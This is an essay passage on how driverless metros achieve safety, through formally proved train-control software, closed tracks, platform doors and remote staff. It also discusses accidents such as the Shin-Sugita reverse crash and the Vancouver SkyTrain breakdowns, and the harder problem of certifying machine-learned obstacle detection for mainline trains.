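A proof about a program also doesn't prevent the computer from making a mistake. A fault in a memory chip can change a number after the software has calculated it correctly. Line 14 guards against this with a "vital coded processor", which Behm, Benoit and colleagues (1999) name in *Météor*, along with B, as the basis of the line's safety. Every value in the processor carries a check code, and each calculation processes the value and its code together. If a fault corrupts one of them, the two almost certainly stop matching, and the equipment falls back to its safe state. This protection is probabilistic, as is the SIL 4 target for dangerous failures. Lecomte and colleagues stress that software cannot meet SIL 4 by itself, even if engineers developed it with B, because hardware failures count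 as well.

The proof tools can also contain errors. Atelier B had not itself been formally developed when line 14's engineers used it, and experts checked its prover by reviewing its workings and basic rules. Siemens uses two code generators so that it does not depend on a single translation from B to Ada.

Track data needs a separate check. To avoid developing new software for every line, Siemens proves a general program once and supplies it with data on the local tracks, points and signals. The proof relies on assumptions about these data, for instance that every set of points has exactly one default position. For the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, there were about 300 such assumptions. Atelier B failed to check about 80 of them, often because it ran out of memory, and checking those by hand took about a month of one person's work. Leuschel and colleagues then used another tool, ProB,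 to check all 300 in a few minutes. It found exactly the same faults in the data as the manual check, and the proof of the general program could not have revealed them.

Checks of this kind have since become routine. In the early 2000s, according to Lecomte and colleagues, people usually needed more than six months to check 100,000 items of data against 1,000 rules, while the data kept changing. Engineers now write the rules in the B language, and a computer applies them in minutes. One rule requires every signal in an interlocking's territory to appear in that interlocking's list of signals. Such rules catch contradictions and omissions, but a wrongly measured gradient could still satisfy every rule, and the braking calculation would then use the wrong slope.

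The hardest thing to check is whether the specification is right. If it permits something dangerous, software can be proved to meet it and still be dangerous. On the Roissy shuttle, engineers compared the abstract machine with the specification documents by reading them, because a prover can't check documents written in ordinary language. They spent 55% of their effort on the abstract model, which set out what the software should do, and 24% on the concrete model that became the code.

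### From the software to the whole railway

A software proof rests on assumptions about brakes, wheels, radio and staff. In the mid-1990s, researchers extended the B method to cover these with a language called Event-B, which can describe equipment and operating procedures as well as programs. The aim is to prove that the whole system is safe if each part does what the others rely on it to do.

Engineers first tried to model an entire signalling system at once. According to Lecomte and colleagues, the only source here for the New York work, the models became long and complicated and still lacked the details needed to settle whether the system was safe. For the new radio-based train control on New York's line 7, the engineers instead looked for the reasoning that had convinced the designers that the system was safe, wrote it down and proved that the reasoning was complete and correct. They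 split it into separate models of one or two pages each, which a non-expert can read. The paper dates this work to 2012 and lists a second project, "Flushing", in 2014, for which reusing the models halved the effort. Line 7 is the Flushing line, so these may be two stages of one project.

In the braking example, the software proof assumes that the train ahead does not move backward. In a system-level proof, engineers have to derive this from something else, such as a device that detects backward movement and stops the train within two metres. With such a device, the limit for the following train must lie more than two metres behind the last reported position of the train ahead, and someone must be responsible for ensuring that the device works. If the designers of the two trains had each left the matter to the other, the proof could not be completed.

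Line 7's trains have drivers, so its proof did not concern a driverless line. But by 2020, according to Lecomte and colleagues, Paris was using the same approach for all its new automatic metro lines. Even a system-level proof covers only the failures that someone thought to include in the models.

### The train that left in the wrong direction

At 20:15 on 1 June 2019, a driverless train at the Shin-Sugita terminus of Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line set off in the wrong direction, ran about 24 metres and hit the buffers at 25 km/h. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously. In *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021), the Japan Transport Safety Board traced the accident to a single broken wire.

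Two wires carried the direction command to the motor controllers, one for outbound and one for inbound travel. Ishida and Yamamoto (2022), a board member and a former one of its staff, set out the controllers' response in *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse*:

| Outbound wire | Inbound wire | Response of the motor controller |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Dead | Drive outbound |
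| Dead | Live | Drive inbound |
| Live | Live | Stop the train |
| Dead | Dead | Keep the last direction |

In the first car, the outbound wire had been rubbing against the edge of a steel beam, probably since the car was built. About an hour before the accident, on an outbound trip, the insulation wore through and the wire burned apart. Neither wire was now live, so the controllers kept the last direction, outbound, and the train finished its trip. On the way back the inbound wire worked normally. At Shin-Sugita the system commanded outbound travel again, but neither wire was live, so the controllers kept the last direction, which was now inbound, towards the buffers.

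Several other systems could have stopped the train, but none did. The trackside equipment did not register a conflict because the train reported its direction from a different pair of wires, which selected the leading cab. The original design used the wires to the motor controllers, but the operator and the vehicle manufacturer had changed this during design reviews to avoid error messages when a train crept backward to correct its stopping position. The train also had a function for detecting backward movement, but it worked only if one of the two direction wires was live. The train was also within the 40 km/h speed limit. The emergency brake came on only when the impact jolted a door open.

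The Japan Transport Safety Board did not find that any of these devices had departed from its specification. The motor controller's specification required it to keep the last direction when both wires were dead, but did not cover a start command arriving in that state. A proof that the controller met its specification would therefore have succeeded without preventing the crash. The danger arose from combining two designs that had each worked elsewhere. On ordinary Japanese trains, the motors generally get no command to pull unless there is a direction command. On the line's older trains, the motor controller did not store a direction.

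The operator, the vehicle manufacturer and the makers of the devices all told investigators that they had not imagined such an accident, although the operator and the vehicle manufacturer had held 32 design reviews and there were 31 further meetings to coordinate the design. The reviews considered broken wires in some circuits but not in this one. The companies also disagreed about who was responsible for what. The vehicle manufacturer regarded the detection of backward movement as an important protection against collisions, while the firm that made the detection device considered it a subsidiary function.

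But the hazard was foreseeable. Six other Japanese operators of unattended trains had systems that compared several sources of information about direction and kept the train still if the sources disagreed. A systematic hazard analysis, which asks what each possible failure would lead to, might well have exposed the problem, but the board notes that manufacturers had seldom done one for domestic trains. Attempting a system-level proof might have exposed it too. An engineer trying to prove that a train moves only in the commanded direction would have been unable to prove it for the last row of the table, provided that the model included a broken wire.

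After the accident, the operator had the software changed so that the motors drive the train only when exactly one of the wires is live, and the emergency brake comes on if the train moves while neither is live. Ishida and Yamamoto call the accident a warning for similar systems around the world.

### How many driverless lines have proved software?

No one appears to have published a count of how many driverless metros had their software developed as line 14's was, so we can't assume that line 14 is typical. The usual figure is about a hundred lines, and Lecomte and colleagues credit Atelier B with "100+ automatic metro lines". That number seems to come from one product, Alstom's Urbalis 400. By their account, it is installed on more than a hundred metros with 1,250 km of line and has a quarter of the CBTC market. Leuschel also writes that around 100 metro lines use it, and that Alstom generates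 its code with the B method. But CBTC can also serve trains with drivers, so we can't tell from this figure how many of the lines are driverless. Siemens uses B as well, but we can't infer from these two companies what other suppliers do.

Only a few driverless lines with proved software can be named. Besides line 14 and the Roissy shuttle, Leuschel and colleagues list Paris line 1, São Paulo line 4 and Barcelona line 9, and Leuschel adds Paris line 4. There are certainly more, but their share of all driverless lines is unknown. More than half of the world's driverless track is now in China, and none of these counts includes a separate figure for China.

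The European standard for railway software recommends formal methods at the two strictest safety levels, SIL 3 and SIL 4, but does not require them. A supplier can reach SIL 4 through testing, reviews and redundant equipment instead. Academic research on formal methods in railways is weak evidence, because it consists mostly of small examples and reports by people who took part in the projects. *Formal Methods in Railways* (Ferrari and ter Beek, 2021) covers 328 studies, of which 24% involved industry and only 1.5% were full case studies.

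The first driverless lines, in Kobe, Lille and Vancouver, opened before the B method existed, and its first industrial use was on line 14. UITP claimed 35 years without deaths, but more than a third of those years came before line 14 opened. The overall record therefore cannot show that proof made driverless metros safe, and it is weak support for seeking similar proofs about AI systems. The twenty or so errors in SACEM are better evidence of what proof can do, because engineers found them in finished software before it carried passengers.

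## How much of the safety comes from the closed track?

Software that keeps a train from passing its limit protects people only if nothing else is on the track, and proving the software correct doesn't keep the track clear. Builders of driverless metros keep it clear with tunnels, viaducts, fences and often platform doors. How much safety this closed track provides depends on the kind of accident. It prevents collisions with cars because it has no level crossings, but train protection prevents collisions between trains. People mostly get onto the track from platforms, where barriers work far better than detectors. When a train breaks down or fills with smoke, passengers depend mainly on staff.

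### What replaces the driver

A metro driver keeps a safe distance from other trains, watches the line, guards the doors and deals with fires and breakdowns. On a driverless line, computers or staff elsewhere can do each of these tasks, or the line can be built so that the task is unnecessary. Most driverless lines combine all three approaches.

| Driver's task | Computers | Construction | Staff elsewhere |
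|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping distance | Train protection enforces it | No crossings or other traffic | Drive trains by hand after a failure |
| Watching the line | Detectors on some lines | Walls, fences, platform doors | Check alarms and clear the track |
| Guarding the doors | Sensors react to trapped objects | Platform doors close off the edge | Check by video |
| Fire or breakdown | Stop the train, raise the alarm | Walkways and exits | Reach the train, lead people out |

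In normal service, computers have fully taken over only the first task, and the way the line is built makes even that task much easier. It keeps out other traffic, so the only vehicle a train can hit is another train.

The driver's task of watching the line is harder to automate. *RailGoerl24* (2025), a paper presenting images for training computers to detect people near railway tracks, describes it as the obstacle to removing drivers from mainline trains. Metros such as Nuremberg's largely avoid the problem because they are closed systems.

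Obstacles still end up on closed tracks. In the French safety report for 2024, Fasquel lists toolboxes and lamps left behind after night work, glass from platform doors, chairs and fire extinguishers thrown by vandals, and a large icicle. Operators find most of these by running the first train of the day without passengers. On line D in Lyon, controllers have inspected the track through cameras on the trains since 2018. Before that, according to Genetec, which supplied the video system, teams had to inspect it in person at regular intervals. So people still do part of the watching, either before service starts or from a control room.

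Lyon's metro operator has published unusually detailed results on its door sensors. Lines B and D run unattended without platform doors. Strips on the edges of the train doors react when somebody pulls at a trapped strap or sleeve, and the train brakes. It can leave again only after someone has checked the doors, on the platform or by video. RATP Dev Lyon's *Présentation et REX sur la fonction d'anti-entraînement sur le métro de Lyon* (2025) reports 2,500 such alarms on line B since 2022, which together stopped the service for less than two hours. No train on the line dragged anyone in that time. The recordings show passengers inside the train setting off the alarm by tugging their belongings free.

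On line D, trains have dragged five people since 2012, and the sensitive strips on the doors failed to detect one of them. In 2022, a 60-year-old woman whose bag and jacket were caught in the doors ran beside the train until she fell. She freed herself, and her jacket dropped onto the track, where it set off a separate detection system. The engineers had learned in 2021 that meeting the European standard for train doors was not enough. Doors with one sensitive strip met the standard but failed to trigger the brake in some tests. Doors with two strips worked well in every new test except one with a wedding dress.

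Drivers miss trapped passengers too. At Belleville station in Paris in October 2024, a driver set off without making the required check while a passenger's coat and skirt were caught in the doors. Other passengers stopped the train with the emergency handles. Platform doors would not remove the need for this check, because they add a second set of doors that can trap people, as in the fatal accident in Shanghai.

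### Lines with open platforms

If barriers account for the safety of driverless metros, lines that lack some of them should be less safe. Vancouver's two older SkyTrain lines, Lyon's line D, Nuremberg's U2 and U3 and London's Docklands Light Railway all have open platform edges. But they are still closed between stations, so comparing them with other driverless lines tests only a small part of the closed track. In 2014 the two Vancouver lines had 33 stations with platforms about 80 metres long, or some 2.6 km of open edge on 49 km of line.

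Vancouver's stations have detectors in the track, not the glass walls Brooks believed they had. On the Expo Line, pressure plates react to a weight of about 4.5 kg. The Millennium Line uses optical sensors. When either system detects something, an approaching train makes an emergency stop, and the trains behind it also stop. An attendant then has to get to the station and check the track before service can resume, which takes between 3 and more than 15 minutes.

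Most of the alarms are false. A bird or a sheet of newspaper can set off the optical sensors, and the plates can go off when a train rolls over a drink can. TransLink, the transit authority, commissioned McNeil Management Services' *Independent Review* (2014) after two long breakdowns. The review reports about 450 alarms and almost 275 emergency stops a month, up from at most 300 alarms and 125 stops a month before the operator adjusted the sensors for safety reasons in late 2013. Track alarms accounted for about half of all delays, and the review warned that staff might be growing used to ignoring them. The sensors are still in service, and TransLink's *Building Capacity for the Future* includes moving them to make room for longer trains.

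A detector can save someone only if the train is far enough away to stop. A train that enters a station at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) needs about 14 + 64 = 78 metres to stop if its emergency brakes take one second to take hold and then slow it at 1.5 metres per second squared. Even a perfect detector could not stop that train before it hit a person who fell 50 metres in front of it. In March 2015 a man died this way at Scott Road station. Investigators concluded that the system had "operated as designed but could not stop the arriving train in time", according to The Georgia Straight's *SkyTrain deaths examined*.

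The newspaper also obtained coroners' figures, which show 75 deaths on the SkyTrain tracks from 1985 to May 2015. At least ten were accidental, and most of the others were suicides. *No plan for platform barriers on SkyTrain despite deaths* (Vaski) reports 86 deaths from 1987 to 2017. In June 2025 another man died after falling backward off a platform. In *Grieving B.C. mom wants SkyTrain barriers installed after son falls on track* (Global News, 2025), TransLink said platform doors are not currently feasible because its different trains have their doors in different places. A study of the alternatives should be ready in 2027.

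These deaths are a reason to install platform doors, but little reason to use drivers. McNeil Management Services found that the train control system had not caused any accidents. A driver has the same brakes as the computer and needs perhaps another second to react, which adds 14 metres to the stopping distance at the speed in the example. Fasquel describes three deaths on the Paris metro in autumn 2024 in which people fell in front of arriving trains and the drivers braked but could not stop in time. Unlike a pressure plate, however, a driver might see someone swaying at the edge and slow down before the fall.

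The French figures for 2024 allow a rough adjustment for traffic, which the 2019 counts of intrusions lacked. Operators recorded 4,280 deliberate intrusions onto tracks without platform doors and 79 onto tracks with them. Driverless lines carried 43% of metro trips that year, or about 900 million, and all of these lines except the two in Lyon have platform doors. Subtracting every metro trip in Lyon leaves at least 670 million trips on lines with doors. Lines without doors, including the Paris express lines, carried at most 1.9 billion. Recorded intrusions were therefore at least 18 times as common per trip on lines without doors. The true gap may be smaller, because operators can count only the intrusions they notice, and nothing automatically detects a person who climbs over a platform door.

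Lyon's line D relies on infrared beams along the tracks at stations. Trains stop when a person or object interrupts the beams, according to *Lyon Metro Ligne D*, a page on the railway site UrbanRail.Net. The fallen jacket set off this system. It is unclear how many people the system has saved, because the French state's report deliberately avoids comparing networks and gives no separate count for the line.

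Nuremberg's metro has no platform doors, so a detection system was specially developed for it, according to *Unattended Automated Metro Nuremberg* by its planning consultants, PB Consult. Fraunhofer says that cameras and radar cover the platforms, and sensors raise an alarm if someone enters a tunnel. If a person falls onto the track, further sensors make the train brake "in time". As in Vancouver, that can be true only if the train is still far enough away to stop. The operator's general verdict is that the results are very positive, but it comes with no count of falls, false alarms or injuries.

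The Docklands Light Railway relies on attendants rather than sensors. They work the doors, so they can see whether anyone is caught. But they may be anywhere on the train when it enters the next station, so there may be no one watching the track ahead. A warning about a person on the track apparently has to come from staff, a passenger or someone watching a camera. It is unclear whether attendants prevent accidents, but they are expensive. McNeil Management Services estimated that putting staff on every SkyTrain train could add almost $20 million a year to an operating budget of $107 million.

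Unattended trains can therefore run for decades without platform doors, but with false alarms and deaths that doors might have prevented. All four of these systems have walls and fences between stations, so their records don't show whether the trains could do without them.

### Why a stopped train is usually safe

The closed track also lets a train stop almost anywhere, a benefit people mention less often. Nothing can hit the train from the side, and its passengers are in a closed vehicle, in many places with a walkway beside it. Engineers can therefore accept delays and have the train brake at the slightest doubt. Vancouver could tolerate 275 emergency stops a month, nearly all of them unnecessary. A car that braked as hard on a motorway for harmless objects, such as sheets of newspaper, would soon cause a crash.

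A stopped train becomes less safe the longer it stands, because passengers lose patience. At 4:38 p.m. on 17 July 2014, a circuit board more than twenty years old failed in one of the computers that controlled Vancouver's trains. Every train in that computer's area stopped, as designed. The first attendant reached a train 24 minutes later. After about half an hour, passengers on some other trains began to open the doors and walk out.

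The controllers had no cameras along the line, so when their screens showed open doors, they had to assume that people were near live rails, and they cut the current. This protected the people outside, but it also switched off the ventilation in every train on that section, on a warm afternoon, which gave the remaining passengers another reason to leave. Without current, the attendants could no longer drive the trains to a station. Even where there was power, a rule allowed them to move only one train at a time. Some passengers waited nearly two hours. No one was injured, but the service took six hours to recover.

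The review recommended that staff reach any stopped train within about 20 minutes, slightly less than the half hour that passengers had waited. To address Samuelsen's worry about passengers left alone, an unattended line needs enough staff nearby to reach them before they act on their own. Gerard McFadden, an engineering director at the English train company Govia Thameslink, told the magazine Undark that it is far better to have someone on the train than to leave 1,300 or 1,700 people waiting for help.

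One passenger can set off a large evacuation. In Toulouse in February 2024, a driverless train missed a station and someone pulled the evacuation handle. More than 1,000 people then had to leave eight trains between stations. In Lille that December, passengers also had to leave eight trains after a computer failure. Such evacuations rarely hurt anyone. Fasquel counts 161 organised and 22 spontaneous ones in France in 2024, of which two went badly, without casualties. From 2016 to 2024, evacuations that went badly injured ten people, all in 2017 and 2018, and smoke injured nobody. These totals combine lines with and without drivers, so they can't show which kind handles an emergency better. Nine years of data also can't rule out a rare disaster.

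Stopping could be deadly in a tunnel fire. In 2003 an arsonist set fire to a train at an underground station in Daegu, South Korea, and a second train pulled in beside it and stopped. Both trains had drivers, but the fire killed 192 people, most of them on the second train, whose driver fled with the master key, leaving many of the doors shut. Metro operators generally try to get a burning train to the next station, where people can leave quickly, but that works only if the train can still move.

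### A car that stops in traffic

A car can also stop, but it usually has to stop where others need to drive. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and in the middle of streets and held up other traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

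Waymo said its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its assessment of the situation. During the power cut, so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and the cars waited where they were.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, nine people can just keep up. If each car sends a request every five minutes, it takes 100. Vancouver had a similar bottleneck in 2014, when about 40 attendants and supervisors covered up to 58 trains and 33 stations. After a failure, staff also had to enter the trains into the control system by hand, one at a time, which took 5 to 10 minutes per train. The review found that the staffing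 suited short, small disruptions, and the same was apparently true at Waymo. In both cities, a single fault stopped many vehicles at once, and each needed help from a person.

The consequences differed because of where the vehicles stopped. A stopped train delays the trains behind it, but it can't block a fire engine. A robotaxi that stops at a dark junction may well keep its own passengers safe while creating a hazard for everyone else. Stopping is therefore only sometimes a safe state for a car, and the computer has to determine when it is and find a suitable place. Both tasks require it to interpret the street.

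Part of the problem is easier to fix. Waymo can let its cars cross more junctions without human confirmation, and Vancouver could have bought equipment that restarts trains automatically, which its newer Canada Line already had. Neither measure changes what surrounds a stopped vehicle.

### The people behind an unattended line

In 2014 the Expo and Millennium lines had no drivers but about 660 employees, or roughly 13 for every kilometre of line. Controllers watched the network, attendants moved between stations, and maintenance crews looked after the trains and track. McNeil Management Services found that staff relied on several procedures that were not written down, and that the employees who had worked there since the 1980s were retiring.

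Staff on driverless lines do many things that the computers can't. One morning in April 2026, a man climbed onto the track at Vancouver's Waterfront station and walked towards the next station. Staff cut the power and held the trains while police searched for him, according to CP24's *SkyTrain service restored after track intrusion in downtown Vancouver* (2026). Police never found him, and service resumed once they were satisfied that he had gone. In France, staff have had to take manual control of driverless trains markedly more often since 2020. Fasquel suggests that this is because old systems are wearing out and new ones still have early faults.

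Ashley Nunes, then a research scientist at MIT, concluded from such arrangements that people remain indispensable. He told Undark that his team had "yet to find a single example" of a safety-critical system or setting without human oversight. The magazine inserted "real-time" in square brackets before "human oversight", which makes the claim much stronger, because people can also oversee a system without monitoring it live.

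The remark still holds for whole transport services, since every unattended metro described here has a control centre and Waymo has remote staff. But it does not hold for every safety-critical device. Train protection systems apply the emergency brake without human approval, and an implanted defibrillator gives its shock whether or not a doctor is watching.

An accident in Vancouver left a driverless metro running without oversight. On 21 July 2014, four days after an earlier breakdown, an electrician using an uninsulated screwdriver caused a short circuit in the control centre. The staff lost their radio, telephones, cameras and most of their screens. The trains kept running, full of passengers. One working monitor showed this, but the staff assumed that everything had stopped. After 13 minutes they reset the main power supply to get their equipment back. The reset cut off the computers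 that control the trains, and the whole network stopped for nearly five hours. If the staff had known that the trains were running, they could have brought each one to a station first.

For those 13 minutes the trains had no effective human oversight, and they kept running safely. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as autonomous if it makes and carries out its own decisions without human supervision. At the level it calls high autonomy, the operator can safely leave the system alone under certain circumstances. SkyTrain met that description by accident, for as long as nothing else went wrong. Thirteen minutes is too short to show that it could run safely without oversight for a day, since an alarm that only an attendant could clear came up every hour or two on average.

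Robotaxi staff do not oversee every decision in real time either. They respond to a car's requests for guidance, but the car does the driving, and nobody working remotely could prevent a collision that develops within a second. But a metro train that needs help can wait on its own track, while some of the robotaxis in San Francisco had to wait in the middle of a junction.

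## What happens when driverless trains leave the closed track?

A mainline railway, part of the national network, has level crossings, mixed traffic and mostly unfenced track. But its trains still run on rails and are kept apart by signals, so automating it is the closest thing to testing a driverless metro without its fence. Ore trains with nobody aboard have crossed public roads in Western Australia since 2018. Passenger trains are much further behind. In September 2026, after three years and about €42.6 million in government funding, a German project presented a train that can drive itself from a siding to a platform at up to 40 km/h.

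European accident statistics suggest how much a fence around the track contributes to safety. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) cites Eurostat figures for 2021 in which 64.5% of deaths in EU railway accidents were people struck by moving trains and 34.3% happened at level crossings. Collisions between trains and all other accidents made up the remaining 1.2%. These figures exclude suicides, which number more than 2,000 a year. Train protection, which mainly keeps trains from hitting each other, would prevent few of these deaths.

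### Replacing the driver's eyes

Metro builders keep obstacles off the track, but a mainline train has to detect them. Tagiew's list includes pedestrians, cars, large animals, trees, rocks, floods, fires and objects hanging from the overhead wire. The train must also work out whether each one is in its path. On a curve, a small error in the estimated distance can make a tree beside the track appear to be on the rails, or a car on the rails appear to be beside them. Drivers also watch for other hazards, such as rails buckled by heat, crossing gates that have failed to close and loads slipping off a passing train.

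Signals are easier, because a railway can send the same information by radio. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a train can receive its limit much as a metro train does under CBTC. On lines without such equipment, a driverless train would need to read the signals with a camera. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (2024) describes an experiment that connected a learned signal detector to a simulated train. The detector reported so many nonexistent stop signals that the train always halted early, which made every run safe but useless. The researchers then added a checker to reject doubtful detections, but it could also reject real stop signals, and in some set-ups only about 63% of the runs were safe.

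A driverless train also has to notice when it has hit something. The standard for driverless metros requires detection no later than the moment of contact. On the mainline, the train or its controllers must then judge what it hit, because hitting a tree branch may call for an inspection, while hitting a person may call for an ambulance. Tagiew knew of only one important study on detecting that a train has run over something. In sidings, some collisions are intentional, since wagons bump together when they couple.

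These tasks rely on machine-learned perception. An engineer can write a rule that a train must not pass its limit, but nobody knows how to write a rule that uses the brightness of a few million pixels to pick out a person, who may be crouching or carrying a ladder, in rain or at dusk. Developers therefore train a model on labelled pictures. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) describes machine learning as the most promising way to replace the driver's perception. It also describes a dilemma, because no set of pictures covers every case, which makes safety harder to demonstrate formally.

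### A person a kilometre away

Distance makes the problem harder than it is for cars. With a two-second delay and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, as in the braking examples for metros, a train at 160 km/h (44.4 metres per second) needs

2 × 44.4 + 44.4²/(2 × 1) ≈ 1,080 metres

to stop. Suppose a camera takes pictures 2,048 pixels wide through a lens that covers 30 degrees. At 1,080 metres, a person half a metre wide fills less than two pixels of that width. A 10-degree lens gives more than five pixels, but on a curve with a radius of 2,000 metres, the track at that distance lies about 15 degrees to one side and outside the picture. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, has a similar difficulty. If its beams are 0.1 degrees apart, the gap between them has grown to 1.9 metres, so a person can stand between two of them. Long-range lidars made for cars typically detect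 dark objects at 200 to 300 metres.

Human drivers can't reliably see that far either. The table lists median detection distances from the experiments and accident statistics that Tagiew collected, and adds the highest speed at which a train could stop within each distance, assuming the same brakes and delay as above.

| What the driver sees | Median distance | Highest speed for stopping in time |
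|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m | 95 km/h |
| Car, by day | 300 m | 81 km/h |
| Person, by day | 240 m | 72 km/h |
| Fallen tree | 60 m | 33 km/h |
| Person or car, at night | under 60 m | under 33 km/h |
| Fallen rock | 30 m | 22 km/h |

A train driver travelling at 160 km/h who brakes on seeing a person 240 metres ahead still hits that person five and a half seconds later, at about 147 km/h. Railways don't expect a driver at full speed to be able to stop within the distance they can see. They rely on signals to keep other trains out of the way and on the law to keep most people off the track. Tagiew therefore treats obstacle detection on railways largely as a way to limit damage.

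Detecting an obstacle too late to stop the train can still save lives. In Tagiew's example, a train at 130 km/h approaches a car stuck on the line. Even if the brakes act at once, the train must detect the car at least 652 metres away to avoid hitting it. If it detects the car at the median distance of 300 metres, the collision happens at about 96 km/h. But the horn sounds as the train starts braking, and the people in the car have 9.6 seconds to get out, compared with 8.3 if the train sounded its horn without braking.

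Emergency braking for a false alarm can hold up the line and damage the train, because many mainline trains cannot release the brake until they have stopped. Real obstacles are so rare that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. If it examined ten pictures a second and wrongly reported an obstacle in one of every 10,000 pictures of clear track, it would stop the train 3.6 times an hour. Real systems compare successive pictures, which greatly reduces false alarms. Tagiew therefore proposes judging detectors by both the distance at which they find a given share of obstacles and the number of false alarms they raise per hour. A developer can nearly always improve one by making the other worse.

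### Holding the machine to the driver's standard

If neither people nor machines can stop a fast train in time, a regulator has to decide how good the machine must be. Under European law, a risk can be shown to be acceptable by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. No code exists for learned obstacle detection. An explicit estimate has to show that the chance per hour of an accident killing one person is below one in 10 million, and that the chance per hour of an accident killing several people is below one in a billion. This requires data on everything from the braking system to how often cows get onto the line.

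That makes comparison with an existing system attractive, and Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that the human driver can serve as that system. The law requires the new and existing systems to have similar functions and interfaces. Experts agree that an ordinary colour camera is similar enough to an eye, so its developer would need a fairly simple comparison of the camera's performance with a driver's. Lidar and radar are too different from an eye, so their developers would need another route to approval, although these sensors may see better in the dark than any driver.

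Someone then has to measure how well human drivers spot obstacles. In the ATO-Sense project, TU Berlin and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) put 43 qualified train drivers in two simulators and asked them to sound the horn as soon as they saw a cube on or beside the track. The cubes measured 90 or 180 centimetres and were either orange, like German railway safety jackets, or brown. They appeared when the train was about 800 metres away and travelling at 40, 100 or 160 km/h. The researchers recorded 711 reactions, including the reaction time and the remaining distance to the cube, and published the data for developers and regulators.

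The data have several weaknesses as a yardstick. The drivers knew that cubes were coming, they never had to decide whether to brake, and all the cubes stood on straight track. The published data also omit the number of cubes that drivers missed altogether, which is the figure most needed to set a safety target. The two simulators also differed in how large the cubes looked. At TU Berlin, a small cube first appeared about as large as a real one would at 800 metres. In DLR's simulator, it looked as large as a real one would at about 460 metres, so the drivers there had an easier task.

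Accident records are more realistic, but operators rarely publish them. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of two years of accidents in an unnamed European region, which found that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and 12% overall. Because the sample was small, the first figure could be anywhere from 16% to 40%. A machine that matched the driver would therefore fail to prevent about seven in ten collisions in good visibility. That might be good enough legally, but the public may not accept it from a machine, especially when compared with a metro where platform doors keep people off the track.

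### Standards written for other software

The European railway software standards suit programs like line 14's. Engineers state in advance what the software must do, trace each requirement to a piece of code, and review or test that code. In a learned detector, no line of code corresponds to "recognise a child in a grey coat". The behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training, and an engineer who reads them learns almost nothing about whether the detector would recognise the child. Engineers can also easily write the requirement "detect every person", but they can't list all the ways a person may look.

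Zeller and colleagues found no safety standard that describes how to develop or approve such a component. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023) also reports a lack of approved standards for certifying autonomous trains. Each new assessment takes so long that railway suppliers update their software only every few months or years, whereas developers expect to retrain a detector whenever it encounters something new. Fisher and colleagues describe railway assessment as strongly schematic, and a fixed scheme gives an assessor little guidance on a product that does not fit it.

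The German project safe.trAIn set out to build a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for learned obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) works through one component, a model that marks which pixels of a camera picture belong to the track. It addresses three concerns: that people may have labelled the training pictures wrongly, that computer-generated pictures may differ from real ones, and that small disturbances may cause the model to make errors. For each concern, the researchers set a goal, derive checkable requirements, and collect evidence that the model meets them. One requirement for labels might be that two people who mark the same picture independently agree on nearly all of the track.

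In the process that Zeller and colleagues propose, developers then test the model alone, in a simulated train and on the real hardware. Next, it runs on a train in "shadow mode", making judgements without controlling anything, before it is allowed to use the brakes. In service, the system checks for scenes unlike its training pictures and switches to a safe state if it finds one. This is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but as with the system-level proofs for metros, the argument covers only the problems that someone has thought of, and an open railway has many more possible problems than a metro.

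Redundancy can help overcome the limits of any single model. The freight study combines detection channels whose failures are meant to be independent. If each of two channels independently misses one obstacle in 1,000, both will miss only one in a million. But if thick fog blinds both, the second channel adds little. The study assesses the risk of such a design only for slow freight trains, whose detectors also need much less range.

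### One route at a time

*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) proposes a method called SACRED that starts from the railway instead of the detector. The researchers developed it with Siemens' support around a hypothetical driverless version of the Berlin S-Bahn, the city's suburban railway. Its seven steps begin with describing the route and its hazards. Analysts check these hazards against drivers' experience and accident reports, rank them, plan for failures and check whether existing technology can meet the resulting demands. The last step sets out the conditions under which the train may run. SACRED is a plan for producing a safety case, and the researchers had not yet tried it on a real train.

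*Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), by the same three researchers and two others, followed with a partial trial. They argue that a railway repeats itself far more than a road does, so a machine can learn one route, as human drivers must, using landmarks as cues to change what it is doing. When a platform edge appears, for instance, the train should start approaching the station. In 25 runs on a simulated line into Newcastle, they compared two statistical models that predict the next movement of the power and brake controls. While the train was cruising, a standard model was right 65–75% of the time, and one that weighted its information according to the situation was right about 80% of the time. When the second model also received the previous control movements, it reached about 90%.

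These figures measure how well a model predicts control inputs, which doesn't show that it can drive safely, and a railway professional had adjusted the weights for this route. In a smaller test in the same paper, the researchers trained a common detection program on a public set of German railway pictures, and it failed to detect green signals at 400 metres. At 125 mph, British drivers should be able to see a signal four to eight seconds before passing it, or 220 to 440 metres away. The German pictures were meant mainly for finding obstacles, so better data might well improve the result, but such data are scarce.

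For *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025), Hunter and his co-authors also interviewed eight drivers, route designers and union safety staff to test three common assumptions: that automation transfers from cars to trains, that railways are ready for it, and that railway safety can be measured. The interviewees largely rejected the first two. A driver has to know the location of signals and crossings kilometres before reaching them, and learning a route takes weeks or months. The interviewees were keen on aids that help a driver read signals, but not on removing the driver.

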